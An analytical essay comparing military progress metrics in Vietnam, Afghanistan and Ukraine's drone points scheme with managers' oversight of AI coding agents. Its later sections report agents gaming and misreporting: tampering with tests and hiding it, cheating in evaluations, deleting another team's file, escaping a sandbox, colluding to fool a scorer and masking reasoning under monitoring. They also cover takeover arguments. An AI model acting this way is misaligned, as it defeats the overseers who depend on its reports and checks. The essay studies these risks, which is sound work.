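In the 1990s, American planners with much better computers than McNamara's returned to quantitative methods called effects-based operations, which were supposed to make the results of military action predictable and measurable. General James Mattis ended the approach in 2008, when he ran the command that had put it into American doctrine. He wrote in a memo that enemies adapt and that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of an action in war. According to Mushen and Schroden, the memo left officers with few workable alternatives.

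The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, set up a formal assessment process at its headquarters in early 2009. It then kept changing it:

| Began | Main method |
|---|---|
| Early 2009 | Weighted averages of many quantitative metrics |
| Mid-2009, under General Stanley McChrystal | Written judgments by field commanders, with numbers in support |
| Mid-2010, under General David Petraeus | Mostly numbers again, which placed each objective on a scale from red to green |
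| Late 2011, under General John Allen | Written answers to a few strategic questions, and written standards for judging each task |
| Mid-2013 | The strategic questions alone, with numbers in annexes |

Each change responded to a real fault. The weighted averages hid local differences, and the head of the first assessment group admitted, "Our metrics suck." A written judgment can explain such differences, but it depends on who writes it, and an official in Washington can't easily compare one judgment with the next.

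The assessments also had two audiences. A commander's staff needed an accurate picture to plan the next operation, while politicians used the assessments to decide whether to keep supporting the war. Mushen and Schroden observed some senior commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan choosing metrics that supported the message they wanted to send home. They don't name the commanders. An audit wouldn't catch this, because every figure in such a report can be correct.

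McChrystal pushed hard to publish the assessments, which would have let outsiders look for what was missing, but his superiors overruled him. Petraeus's assessments were classified too. By early 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War in Afghanistan*, he and other leaders were pointing to progress on the ground. He may well have been right about particular places, but the public heard his conclusions without seeing the assessments behind them.

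Numbers were more useful when someone had first worked out what they would show. In Anbar, a province in western Iraq, analysts compared the number of attacks by American-led forces with the number by insurgents. They reasoned that choosing when to fight is one of the few advantages a weak force has over a strong one, so a commander who is winning should be taking that advantage away. Enthoven's staff made a similar count once, in 1967, from 56 fights. Schroden helped develop the Anbar metrics, so his praise for them isn't neutral, but he does say which theory each one was meant to test.

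The command in Kabul had a harder job because it wasn't clear what winning meant. The American Security Project's *Measuring Success* (2012) points out that the two sides were fighting different wars. The coalition carried out sweeping operations, built infrastructure and trained Afghan forces. The Taliban only had to shake confidence in the Afghan government and outlast Western patience.

### The Afghan army on paper

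Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008. The office audited the American effort and published figures on it every quarter. In 2010 it found that the coalition's ratings had overstated what Afghan army and police units could do. Some units with the top rating couldn't keep operating on their own.

From late 2015 SIGAR also published the coalition's ratings of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts. Like the Hamlet Evaluation System, these graded local conditions. Officers judged each district on governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications, and placed it in one of five classes from government control to insurgent control. The share of districts under government control or influence fell from 72 percent in November 2015 to 54 percent in October 2018. The command then stopped producing the ratings and told SIGAR that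 they did little to help the commander make decisions.

That may have been true, since the ratings were subjective and a commander had better intelligence. But SIGAR replied that the ratings were the only unclassified measure that had consistently tracked security across the country. The command had also classified many figures on the Afghan forces in 2017, at the Afghan government's request, though it later released some of them again. Officials who distrust a metric can have good reasons for dropping it, but dropping it after three years of decline and publishing nothing in its place looks bad.

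Even the headcount of the Afghan forces was inflated. Commanders listed "ghost soldiers", who didn't exist or no longer served, and pocketed their pay. American officials responded with a payroll system tied to fingerprints and other biometric records. In 2019 the coalition began counting only people enrolled in that system, and the reported strength fell by tens of thousands.

In the spring of 2021 the Afghan forces still had about 300,000 people on their rolls. That August the Taliban captured nearly all the provincial capitals in about ten days and entered Kabul. Khalid Payenda, who had resigned as finance minister shortly before Kabul fell, later said that most of the 300,000 had never existed. He had reason to blame the generals, and nobody can now check his claim. SIGAR put more weight on morale, which fingerprint checks could not measure. It judged the main cause of the collapse to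 be the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors, which convinced many Afghan soldiers that they were on their own.

### Connable's written reports

Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine officer, thought the problem was combining local facts at all. His *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) compares the assessments in Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, he argues that counterinsurgency is a set of local struggles, so a process that collects and combines figures centrally does not fit the war it describes. He found faults in what the military chose to count, how consistently it counted and how it used the results.

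An example in the review goes further than Connable does. Suppose roadside bombs increase by the same number in two hamlets, but in one a beaten enemy is making a last effort, while in the other insurgents are settling in. Both counts are accurate, so more careful counting wouldn't make their sum meaningful.

Connable proposes contextual assessment instead. Each unit writes an account of its own area, using numbers where they help to explain it. The next headquarters adds its own view and passes the original up with it, so readers at the top can still see what the unit wrote. Under this system, the captain in the earlier example could have written down his doubts about the four bodies, and an officer at division could have read them.

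This would fix the loss of information on the way up, but nobody in Washington can read hundreds of district reports every month. Someone would have to summarise them, and busy officials might read only the summary. A captain who wants a promotion can also slant a written report as easily as a number. And in Vietnam, the people with direct knowledge often believed the war was going as well as the charts indicated.

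There is little sign that anyone has tried the idea in full. Allen's redesign of ISAF's process came closest. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a notice of the book, mentions that ISAF made the change after Connable finished writing. The redesign used written standards adapted from a system the Marines ran in Anbar in 2007. There, a working group met weekly, argued about how key towns measured up and took its ratings straight to the commanding general. But ISAF used the standards for less than two years. When it simplified the process in 2013, it kept the broad questions meant for senior leaders and dropped the assessment of individual campaign tasks. Mushen and Schroden, whose history ends in 2014, give no evidence on whether decisions improved while the standards were in use.

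### Two videos for every claim

Ukraine began its points scheme, the Army of Drones Bonus, as a pilot in August 2024. Units earn "ePoints" for killing or badly wounding Russian soldiers and for destroying equipment. They spend the points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare gear in the Brave1 Market, an online government shop. By April 2026, 95 percent of drone units had joined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

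A crew normally needs two videos to make a claim, one from the attack drone as it closes on the target and one from a second drone that films the result. Soldiers upload them to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software. Analysts in an office block in Kyiv then watch the footage and award the points, as the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes. They use separate scores for hitting a target and for destroying it.

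Having someone outside the unit check each claim fixes much of what was wrong with the body counts in Vietnam. The analyst in Kyiv can see whether there was a target, and often whether the man was a soldier. Any remaining error also tends to be an undercount, whereas the Vietnam counts were inflated. In *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026), Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says that his pilots count only losses verified in DELTA and that the real toll is therefore higher.

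The totals are still easy to misread because a hit need not mean the drone destroyed anything, as Averre (2026) notes in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. The totals also include shelters and Russian drones shot down, according to the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. The ministry recorded 105,798 hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, and it claimed more than 2 million for the year by mid-November.

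Casualties don't seem to have risen as fast as hits. The ministry attributed more than 320,000 Russian dead and seriously wounded to those 2 million hits, or about 30,000 a month. It had already reported 35,200 for April. An official who watched only total hits would think the drones did two and a half times as much damage in October as in January.

### What a soldier or a tank is worth

The ministry changes the points to steer the units. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." The values are now classified, but officials and soldiers have revealed many of them:

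| Date | Reported values |
|---|---|
| First year | Tank destroyed 40, tank damaged 20, rocket launcher up to 50, infantryman 2 or 3 |
| Mid-2025 | Infantryman 6, then 12; a captured soldier worth ten times a dead one |
| August 2025 | Tank 8, drone pilot 25 |
| September 2025 | Points for hitting soldiers doubled |
| April 2026 | Drone operator worth twice an infantryman |
| December 2026 | Jet-powered attack drone worth five times an ordinary one |

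Reports disagree about some of the dates, and it isn't clear whether the doubling in September 2025 raised the value of an infantryman to 12 points or from 12 to 24. The last public figure was 12, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The claim that a tank's value fell to 8 points comes from a drone soldier interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

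National Guard units had earned 1.7 million points worth $195 million by November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). At about $115 a point, the 12 points for killing an infantryman would be worth nearly $1,400. That could buy about four cheap radio-controlled attack drones, which cost $350 each according to the Kyiv Independent.

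The first point values had a bad effect that their designers apparently hadn't expected. Shevko (2025) reports in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* that some crews chased armoured vehicles, which were worth far more than infantry, while Russian infantry pushed dangerously close. After heated meetings between the commander-in-chief and leading drone commanders, the value of an infantryman went up. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, then complained that an infantryman was worth 12 points and a skilled drone operator, who was far more dangerous, only 3.2. The ministry later raised the value of a drone operator too.

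Ukraine's officials deserve credit for listening to soldiers' complaints and changing the values within months, whereas MACV went on asking for body counts for years. The scheme also leaves some decisions to people with direct knowledge. The government sets the priorities, but each unit picks the equipment that suits its crews and conditions (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). Units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the market's first year.

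Soldiers have many complaints, though. One told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, or attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Shevko heard that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours and moved drones away from quiet sectors. New units with few drones also struggle to earn the points they need to get more. Yuriy Fedorenko, a drone commander, blames a selfish minority of officers for the worst of this, and describes two units that each insisted the other take credit for a shared kill. He may be right that most behave well, but a scheme that ranks units publicly and gives them drones according to their score makes selfishness more rewarding.

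### Infantry at the front, trucks behind it

The demand for proof also creates a bias against useful attacks that are hard to film. A soldier from the 411th drone regiment told Shevko that his crews flew 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, where they couldn't confirm what they hit, and that "those missions don't count."

Suppose, using invented odds, that a crew has ten drones. Near the front it can hit and film three infantrymen, earning 12 points each, or 36 in total. Far behind the front it can hit two supply trucks, but it has only a one-in-ten chance of filming each hit. Even if a filmed truck hit earned 40 points, the crew could expect only 8 points from the mission. The ministry would have to offer 180 points a truck for both missions to earn the same expected points, and crews would then look for the few trucks that are easy to film. Other trucks would still get through even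 if the analysts in Kyiv checked every claim perfectly.

Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in a Ukrainian brigade until 2025, argued early in 2026 that Ukraine was losing ground because ePoints had given units a false incentive to hunt infantry, while hardly anyone attacked Russian supplies and drone crews 10 to 40 kilometres behind the front. By contrast, the Institute for the Study of War had found that by the spring of 2025 the Russians were systematically using drones against Ukrainian supply routes, ahead of their summer offensive. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* describes the dispute that followed O'Leary's criticism.

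Brovdi blamed a lack of resources. His forces covered less than a third of the front, and the army corps commanders they supported all asked them to attack infantry. Their average strike landed 1.44 kilometres behind the line. Infantry made up 39 percent of their targets, though his plan called for 30. Karpiuk largely agreed with O'Leary but thought the old tactics no longer worked, because the Russians now jammed the usual drone frequencies behind their own lines and shot down scout drones.

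These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the figures how much the points contributed. A corps commander with Russians approaching his trenches would ask for help against them even if nobody earned points for it. Still, the government had recently doubled the reward for a kind of target that crews were already attacking more than planned, so at best the points did nothing to correct the imbalance.

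*Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, 'Ace' Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* (Korshak, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Ukraine had concentrated its best drone units against the supply lines to Crimea. The Kyiv Independent was also describing an increasingly effective campaign against targets 20 kilometres or more behind the front. O'Leary's complaint therefore no longer held in the same form. Someone had judged that those roads mattered more than another month of infantry kills, a question that counting verified videos could not have settled.

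### Another crossover point

In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the "optimal level" of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month, enough to exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. This is the same goal as Westmoreland's crossover point, but with much better evidence for the losses. Fedorov said that April was the fifth consecutive month in which Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise, although his ministry's count of the losses was well below 50,000.

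The calculation is still weak on what happens to casualties afterwards and how Moscow responds. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish research organisation, points out that Ukraine's figures combine the dead with the wounded, some of whom may return to the front. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, thought it reasonable to believe that Russia was losing more men than it recruited. But he said its forces were "not significantly shrinking" and that it would not run out of manpower.

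Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said Russia's losses had an effect, because Russia had to use its recruits as replacements and put off expanding its army. He also said that "just killing Russian infantry" wouldn't win the war. Ukraine can check its progress against a front line, which Westmoreland mostly lacked. In the spring of 2026, the Black Bird Group's maps showed, independently of the points, that the Russian advance had clearly slowed since late 2025.

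## AI agents: what the dashboard shows and what the agents did

An AI agent leaves a fuller record of its work than a drone crew with two cameras does. Its transcript shows what it read, wrote and did during a task, but a manager's dashboard leaves out nearly all of that. In tests during 2026, agents broke rules to pass automated checks and often didn't admit it when asked. In one set of tests, the best model cheated in less than 1% of runs and the worst in more than half. Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

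### One bug fix, from transcript to dashboard

The following example is invented. A manager at a software company sets goals for 40 coding agents, which finish about 1,000 tasks a month. Her dashboard shows the number of tasks completed, the share of tests passed, the number of changes merged into the company's software, and the cost. It also shows the agent's short summary of each task.

She asks for a fix because some customers' invoices show the wrong total. An agent finds that the program rounds discounts too early, and it corrects the rounding. It then runs the company's 212 automated tests, each of which checks the software's answer in one case. One test fails because the corrected program pays a refund of $20.01 instead of the $19.99 specified in the test.

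Either the test is out of date or the fix has broken refunds. The agent tries three other ways of rounding, and the test fails each time. It opens the test, changes the expected refund to $20.01 and reruns all 212 tests, which pass. It has also come across 60 old refunds with odd amounts. It notes in its reasoning that someone should look at them, and carries on. A second agent reviews the change, confirms that the tests pass, and merges it.

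The agent's summary reads, "Fixed rounding in invoice totals and updated an outdated test. All tests pass." The dashboard adds one completed task, one merged change and $4 in cost, and shows a pass rate of 100 percent.

All the figures are accurate. The only doubtful word in the summary is "outdated", because the agent never found out whether the test was out of date. If it was, the fix is fine. But the figures would be the same whether the agent had carefully worked out the correct refund or only made the failure go away. The manager also never hears about the 60 odd refunds, which might matter more to the company than the invoices did.

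She could find all of this in the transcript in a few minutes, if she knew that this was the one to open.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Summaries like this one have become much more honest, at least in tests. Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and behaviour, with its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

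With the older model, a manager would have been foolish to rely on the summaries at all. If the newer model's rate held in her company, about 46 of her 1,000 summaries would be dishonest, and she wouldn't know which. That is a huge improvement, but she would also be more tempted to stop checking.

Asking an agent whether it broke any rules doesn't establish whether it did, either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models this after cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a hidden string of letters and numbers by breaking into a simulated system. The rules limited what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how an automated monitor checked each run and flagged actions outside those limits, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. Every model sometimes tried to cheat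 without being prompted to.

When the researchers asked about the cheating, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. Often it didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

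AISI had accidentally made one of these tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Managers also set impossible tasks by accident, and a report that such a task is complete should worry them more than a report that it failed.

The research group METR tests AI systems, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which agents' misbehavior involved both overreach and deception. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

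This is fairly reassuring, because it suggests that someone who reads the transcript will find the evidence there. But the list can't prove it, because METR could only collect incidents that somebody had noticed, and people would be least likely to notice those in which the agent had erased the evidence.

Complaints from users have the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, most of them minor. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them reward hacking, 87 metric spoofing and 45 test tampering, with some reports given more than one label. The 217 are 6 percent of the complaints, but the share of tasks is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed. Nobody has verified the reports either. Users are also more likely to notice a deleted file than a faked result, so the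 collection probably understates how much of the misbehaviour is gaming.

### Cheating to pass the check

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automated checks, so Goodhart's law can apply to an agent even though it has no career to protect. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) study agents that build machine-learning models and are judged by a single test score. Such an agent can alter the program that calculates or reports the score, or look at the test's answers while it trains the model. Either trick can raise the score without improving the model. A manager who sees only the score can't tell either trick from good engineering, so Atinafu and Cohen's benchmark tracks the agent's changes and logs the files it opens.

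The widest public comparison of cheating rates is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These are some of the results:

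| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A dashboard that tracked free space would have shown an excellent result.

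Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be chance, so a company choosing a model should take it seriously. Smaller differences mean much less, because the results are uncertain by a few points. Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the tests can't firmly separate it from models that scored a few points higher or lower.

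These figures are not cheating rates for ordinary work. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, almost exactly what Fable 5.2 scored. That agent would cheat constantly at a company whose tasks all resembled the one scenario, and might never cheat at a company where none did. A manager who saw only the average couldn't tell how often the agent would cheat on her company's tasks.

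A test scenario can also reveal cheating only if it offers a way to cheat. Many ordinary tasks offer no tempting shortcut, which suggests that agents cheat less often in ordinary work than in tests. But ordinary goals are often vaguer than a test's, and some are impossible, which could make cheating more common.

Other tests also show how much the task matters. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. The model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that older models, such as OpenAI's o3, were quite sensitive to simple changes in the prompt, and concluded that such evaluations are noisy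 and easy to game.

### Agents that copy each other

Tests of single agents also don't show how agents behave when they can see each other's work, as they would in the manager's shared software. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models. Vaid told some agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which is roughly what a manager implies when she judges agents by tests passed. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33 percent of these agents cheated.

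After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated. Labeling a cheat "rejected" gave little protection, since most agents still copied it. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record of past submissions. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

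Vaid's tasks gave agents an opportunity to cheat, so the percentages, like Gray Swan's, don't carry over well to ordinary work. The comparisons are more useful, because the experiments changed only what an agent had seen. They suggest that a manager who finds the edited refund test in her company's software should both restore the test and remove the example from any records her other agents read.

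Agents can also cheat together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Counting use, and feeling faster

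Even an accurate dashboard can mislead if it counts activity instead of results. Some technology companies have kept internal leaderboards that rank employees by how much AI they use, often measured in tokens, the fragments of text that AI developers charge for. An employer might reasonably start with such a count to get reluctant staff to try new tools, but it rewards them for running up a cost. Suppose one engineer solves a problem with a single clear request, while another assigns ten agents to it and discards nine of the answers. The second engineer ranks higher for getting the same result with perhaps ten times as many tokens. Engineers can also raise their rank by leaving agents running on work that nobody needs.

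The number of tasks completed has a similar weakness, because an agent or its manager can split one bug fix into three tasks. The number of changes merged rises when agents write more software, whether or not customers want it.

A manager who instead asks her engineers whether the agents save them time can get a badly wrong answer. In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well, and collected 246 real tasks from them. For each task, it decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

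The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on people who needed little help with their own projects, so it is poor evidence about whether today's agents save time. It is much better evidence about self-reports, because skilled people judging their own work, with no obvious reason to exaggerate, were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all.

In follow-up results METR published in February 2026, developers returning from the first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster, although neither result ruled out no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks where it helped most were likely to be missing. A trial like this needs people to do some of their work without AI, and fewer will agree to that as the tools become more useful.

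The follow-up makes a large slowdown look unlikely for these developers by late 2025. But a manager still can't learn how much time her agents save by counting what they produce or by asking her staff how they feel. She would need to compare similar tasks done with and without the agents, and include the time people spend checking and repairing their work.

### Reading 50 transcripts out of 1,000

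The manager could also read a random sample of transcripts. How much she would learn depends on how many agents cheat. As an illustration, if her agents cheated at the rate Fable 5.2 did in Gray Swan's tests, 41 of the 1,000 tasks marked complete would involve undetected cheating.

If she reads one transcript, the chance that it is honest is 95.9 percent. If she reads 50, the chance that all of them are honest is 0.959 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 12 percent. So she has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one cheat. The general formula is:

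*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − cheating rate)^number read*

At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent, the chance is only about 33 percent. Both results assume that she recognises every cheat she reads. The last column of the table shows the chances if she recognises only half.

| Cheating rate | Cheats in 1,000 tasks | Average number in 50 transcripts | Chance of finding at least one | The same, if she recognises half |
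|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 41 | 2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.8% | 8 | 0.4 | 33% | 18% |

She has an 88 percent chance of learning that cheating happens, but on average she would find only two of the 41 cheats, and the other 39 would stay in the company's software. If each transcript takes her 20 minutes, the review would take nearly 17 hours.

She would also learn little about how often her agents cheat. If she finds two cheats in 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so she couldn't tell from one month to the next whether her agents were improving. If she finds none, the rate could still be 5 percent. If there were eight cheats among the 1,000 transcripts, she would have to read about 310 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

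The sample also has to be random. Vaid's results suggest that cheats come in clusters, because agents copy their neighbours. Clustering doesn't affect a random sample from the whole month, but a manager who reads 50 transcripts from one project could easily find a dozen cheats or none.

### Whether a reader would recognise the cheat

She probably doesn't recognise every cheat. In the invoice example, the agent edited a test and called it outdated. A tired reader might well accept that, and a careful one would have to work out the correct refund to be sure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting such cheats. The benchmark plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A manager could mix a few such tasks in with her own, but they would show only whether her agents exploit the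 loopholes she had thought of.

Obvious cheats are easier to catch. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could easily cheat on, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting the unambiguous cases. Adding tests that the agents hadn't seen improved detection only slightly, which is surprising because hidden tests are an obvious remedy for gaming the visible ones.

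AI judges could make the manager's reading far more productive. Suppose a judge reads all 1,000 transcripts, catches 80 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest tasks. These rates are invented. With 41 cheats, it flags 33 of them along with 19 honest tasks. She then reads 52 transcripts, about as many as before, and finds 33 cheats instead of two. At the lower cheating rate of 0.8 percent, the judge flags about six cheats and 20 honest tasks, so most of the transcripts she reads are honest, but she reads only half as many. The judge will still miss some cheats, probably the subtlest ones, so she should also read a few of the transcripts it passed.

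There is little public evidence on how often managers open transcripts. Organisations that test AI models do so regularly. AISI's staff manually review transcripts for all the capability results they publish, to check that cheating hasn't inflated them. When NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search old test runs for cheating, people confirmed every successful cheat it reported, and the agency still warned that the tool could have missed some. A manager whose dashboard shows 1,000 completed tasks has less time and less reason to look than these specialists, who have results to defend, so she probably reads far fewer transcripts.

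### Agents that suspect a test

Test results are also harder to trust when a model can detect that it is being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, says that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

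Suppose a hypothetical agent suspects a test in 96 percent of its test runs and never cheats in those, but cheats in 20 percent of the rest. Its measured cheating rate is 20 percent of the remaining 4 percent, or 0.8 percent. If it never suspects a test in ordinary work, it will cheat there 20 percent of the time, 25 times the measured rate. There is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.8 percent, behaves like this, but the score alone can't rule it out. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops models from learning them in training, but a model may still notice that a situation looks like a test.

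Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos 5.2 acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. It examined the model's internal workings during automated behaviour tests, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5, but complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

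A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, or it may take the situation less seriously because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Recognising a test can also help a model cheat on it. MIRI's report describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. In that case, recognising the test made the model's behaviour look worse than it might in ordinary work.

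Transcripts of ordinary work avoid part of this problem, since the agent has less reason to think the task is staged. But the manager should be careful about announcing her audits, because OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning once they were told a monitor was watching.

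## Where supervising AI agents resembles the Vietnam cases and where it differs

An AI agent supplies much of the evidence its manager uses to judge it, just as an American rifle company counted the enemy dead it claimed to have killed. The big difference is that the manager can check a nearly complete record of the work, which McNamara never had. The record helps only if someone reads it and can tell good work from bad.

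### From the worker to the person who sets the goal

| Question | Vietnam | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the number? | The unit that fought, or an adviser who relied on local officials | The agent that did the work, and tests that it can sometimes edit |
| What rewards them? | Promotion, medals and leave | Training that reinforces whatever scored well |
| Who can check? | Hardly anyone, once the unit had moved on | Anyone with access to the transcript |
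| How soon do errors come to light? | After months or years, if ever | Often within days for software, much later for research or forecasts |
| Can the person who set the goal judge the result? | Rarely | Usually for a bug fix, but not in a field she doesn't know |

An agent can also have some control over what counts as success, as the one in the invoice example did when it changed the test. This is more like the gunship crews over Laos adopting their own rule for when a truck counted as destroyed than like inventing bodies.

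Agents don't have a battalion commander's motive to inflate body counts, but training can produce similar behaviour. Developers can't score helpfulness or code quality directly, so they use proxies such as user ratings and passed tests, as MIRI explains. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, including any cheating the grader missed. The Army did something similar when it promoted officers who reported high counts, and both processes can produce false reports even if nobody wants them.

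The Viet Cong hid their dead and chose when to fight, so they were trying to conceal much of what MACV wanted to know. Most companies don't have this problem. A customer with a wrong invoice wants the company to know and will probably complain within days. But a customer who gets back two cents too much may never mention it, and a bad sales forecast can take a year to go wrong, by which time there are plenty of other explanations for the error.

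The manager in the invoice example could judge the fix if she looked, because she knows how refunds should work. She couldn't judge an agent's work if she set it goals in a field she didn't understand. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says the most likely dangerous future is one in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

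### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

Christiano had been worried about this for years. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described two ways in which AI could go badly wrong. One involves systems that seek power. The other involves measurement, and the argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can easily tell whether reported crime has fallen, but not whether it has prevented crime.
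2. Anyone with a measurable goal can try many strategies and keep whichever moves the number. Machine learning makes this kind of search far more powerful, but it helps much less with goals that nobody can score.
3. People and organisations with measurable goals therefore pull further ahead of those without them.
4. When a proxy goes wrong, people notice and patch it, and for a while this works. But as the strategies get harder to follow, people need AI systems to find the problems, and those systems have learned from proxies too.

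People would gradually lose influence over where society was heading, and there might never be an obvious moment to object. Christiano explained in a reply to Richard Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* that successful organisations already tend to be the ones that pursue what is easy to measure. He didn't assume that competition would get fiercer.

Here is an invented example of the second step. A company wants fewer complaints, and there are 100 things it could try. Ninety of them improve the service and cut complaints slightly. The other ten make the complaint form harder to find and cut complaints by half. A human team that tries three ideas at random has only a 27 percent chance of trying any of those ten. An AI system that tries all 100 and keeps the one that cuts complaints the most will certainly choose one of them. It does so because it searches more thoroughly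 than the team, not because it is malicious or uses a worse measure.

Christiano wrote in the comments that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He was describing what failure would probably look like if they didn't. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that such an intermediate state wouldn't last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly tried to do what they wanted, would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to reverse it, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

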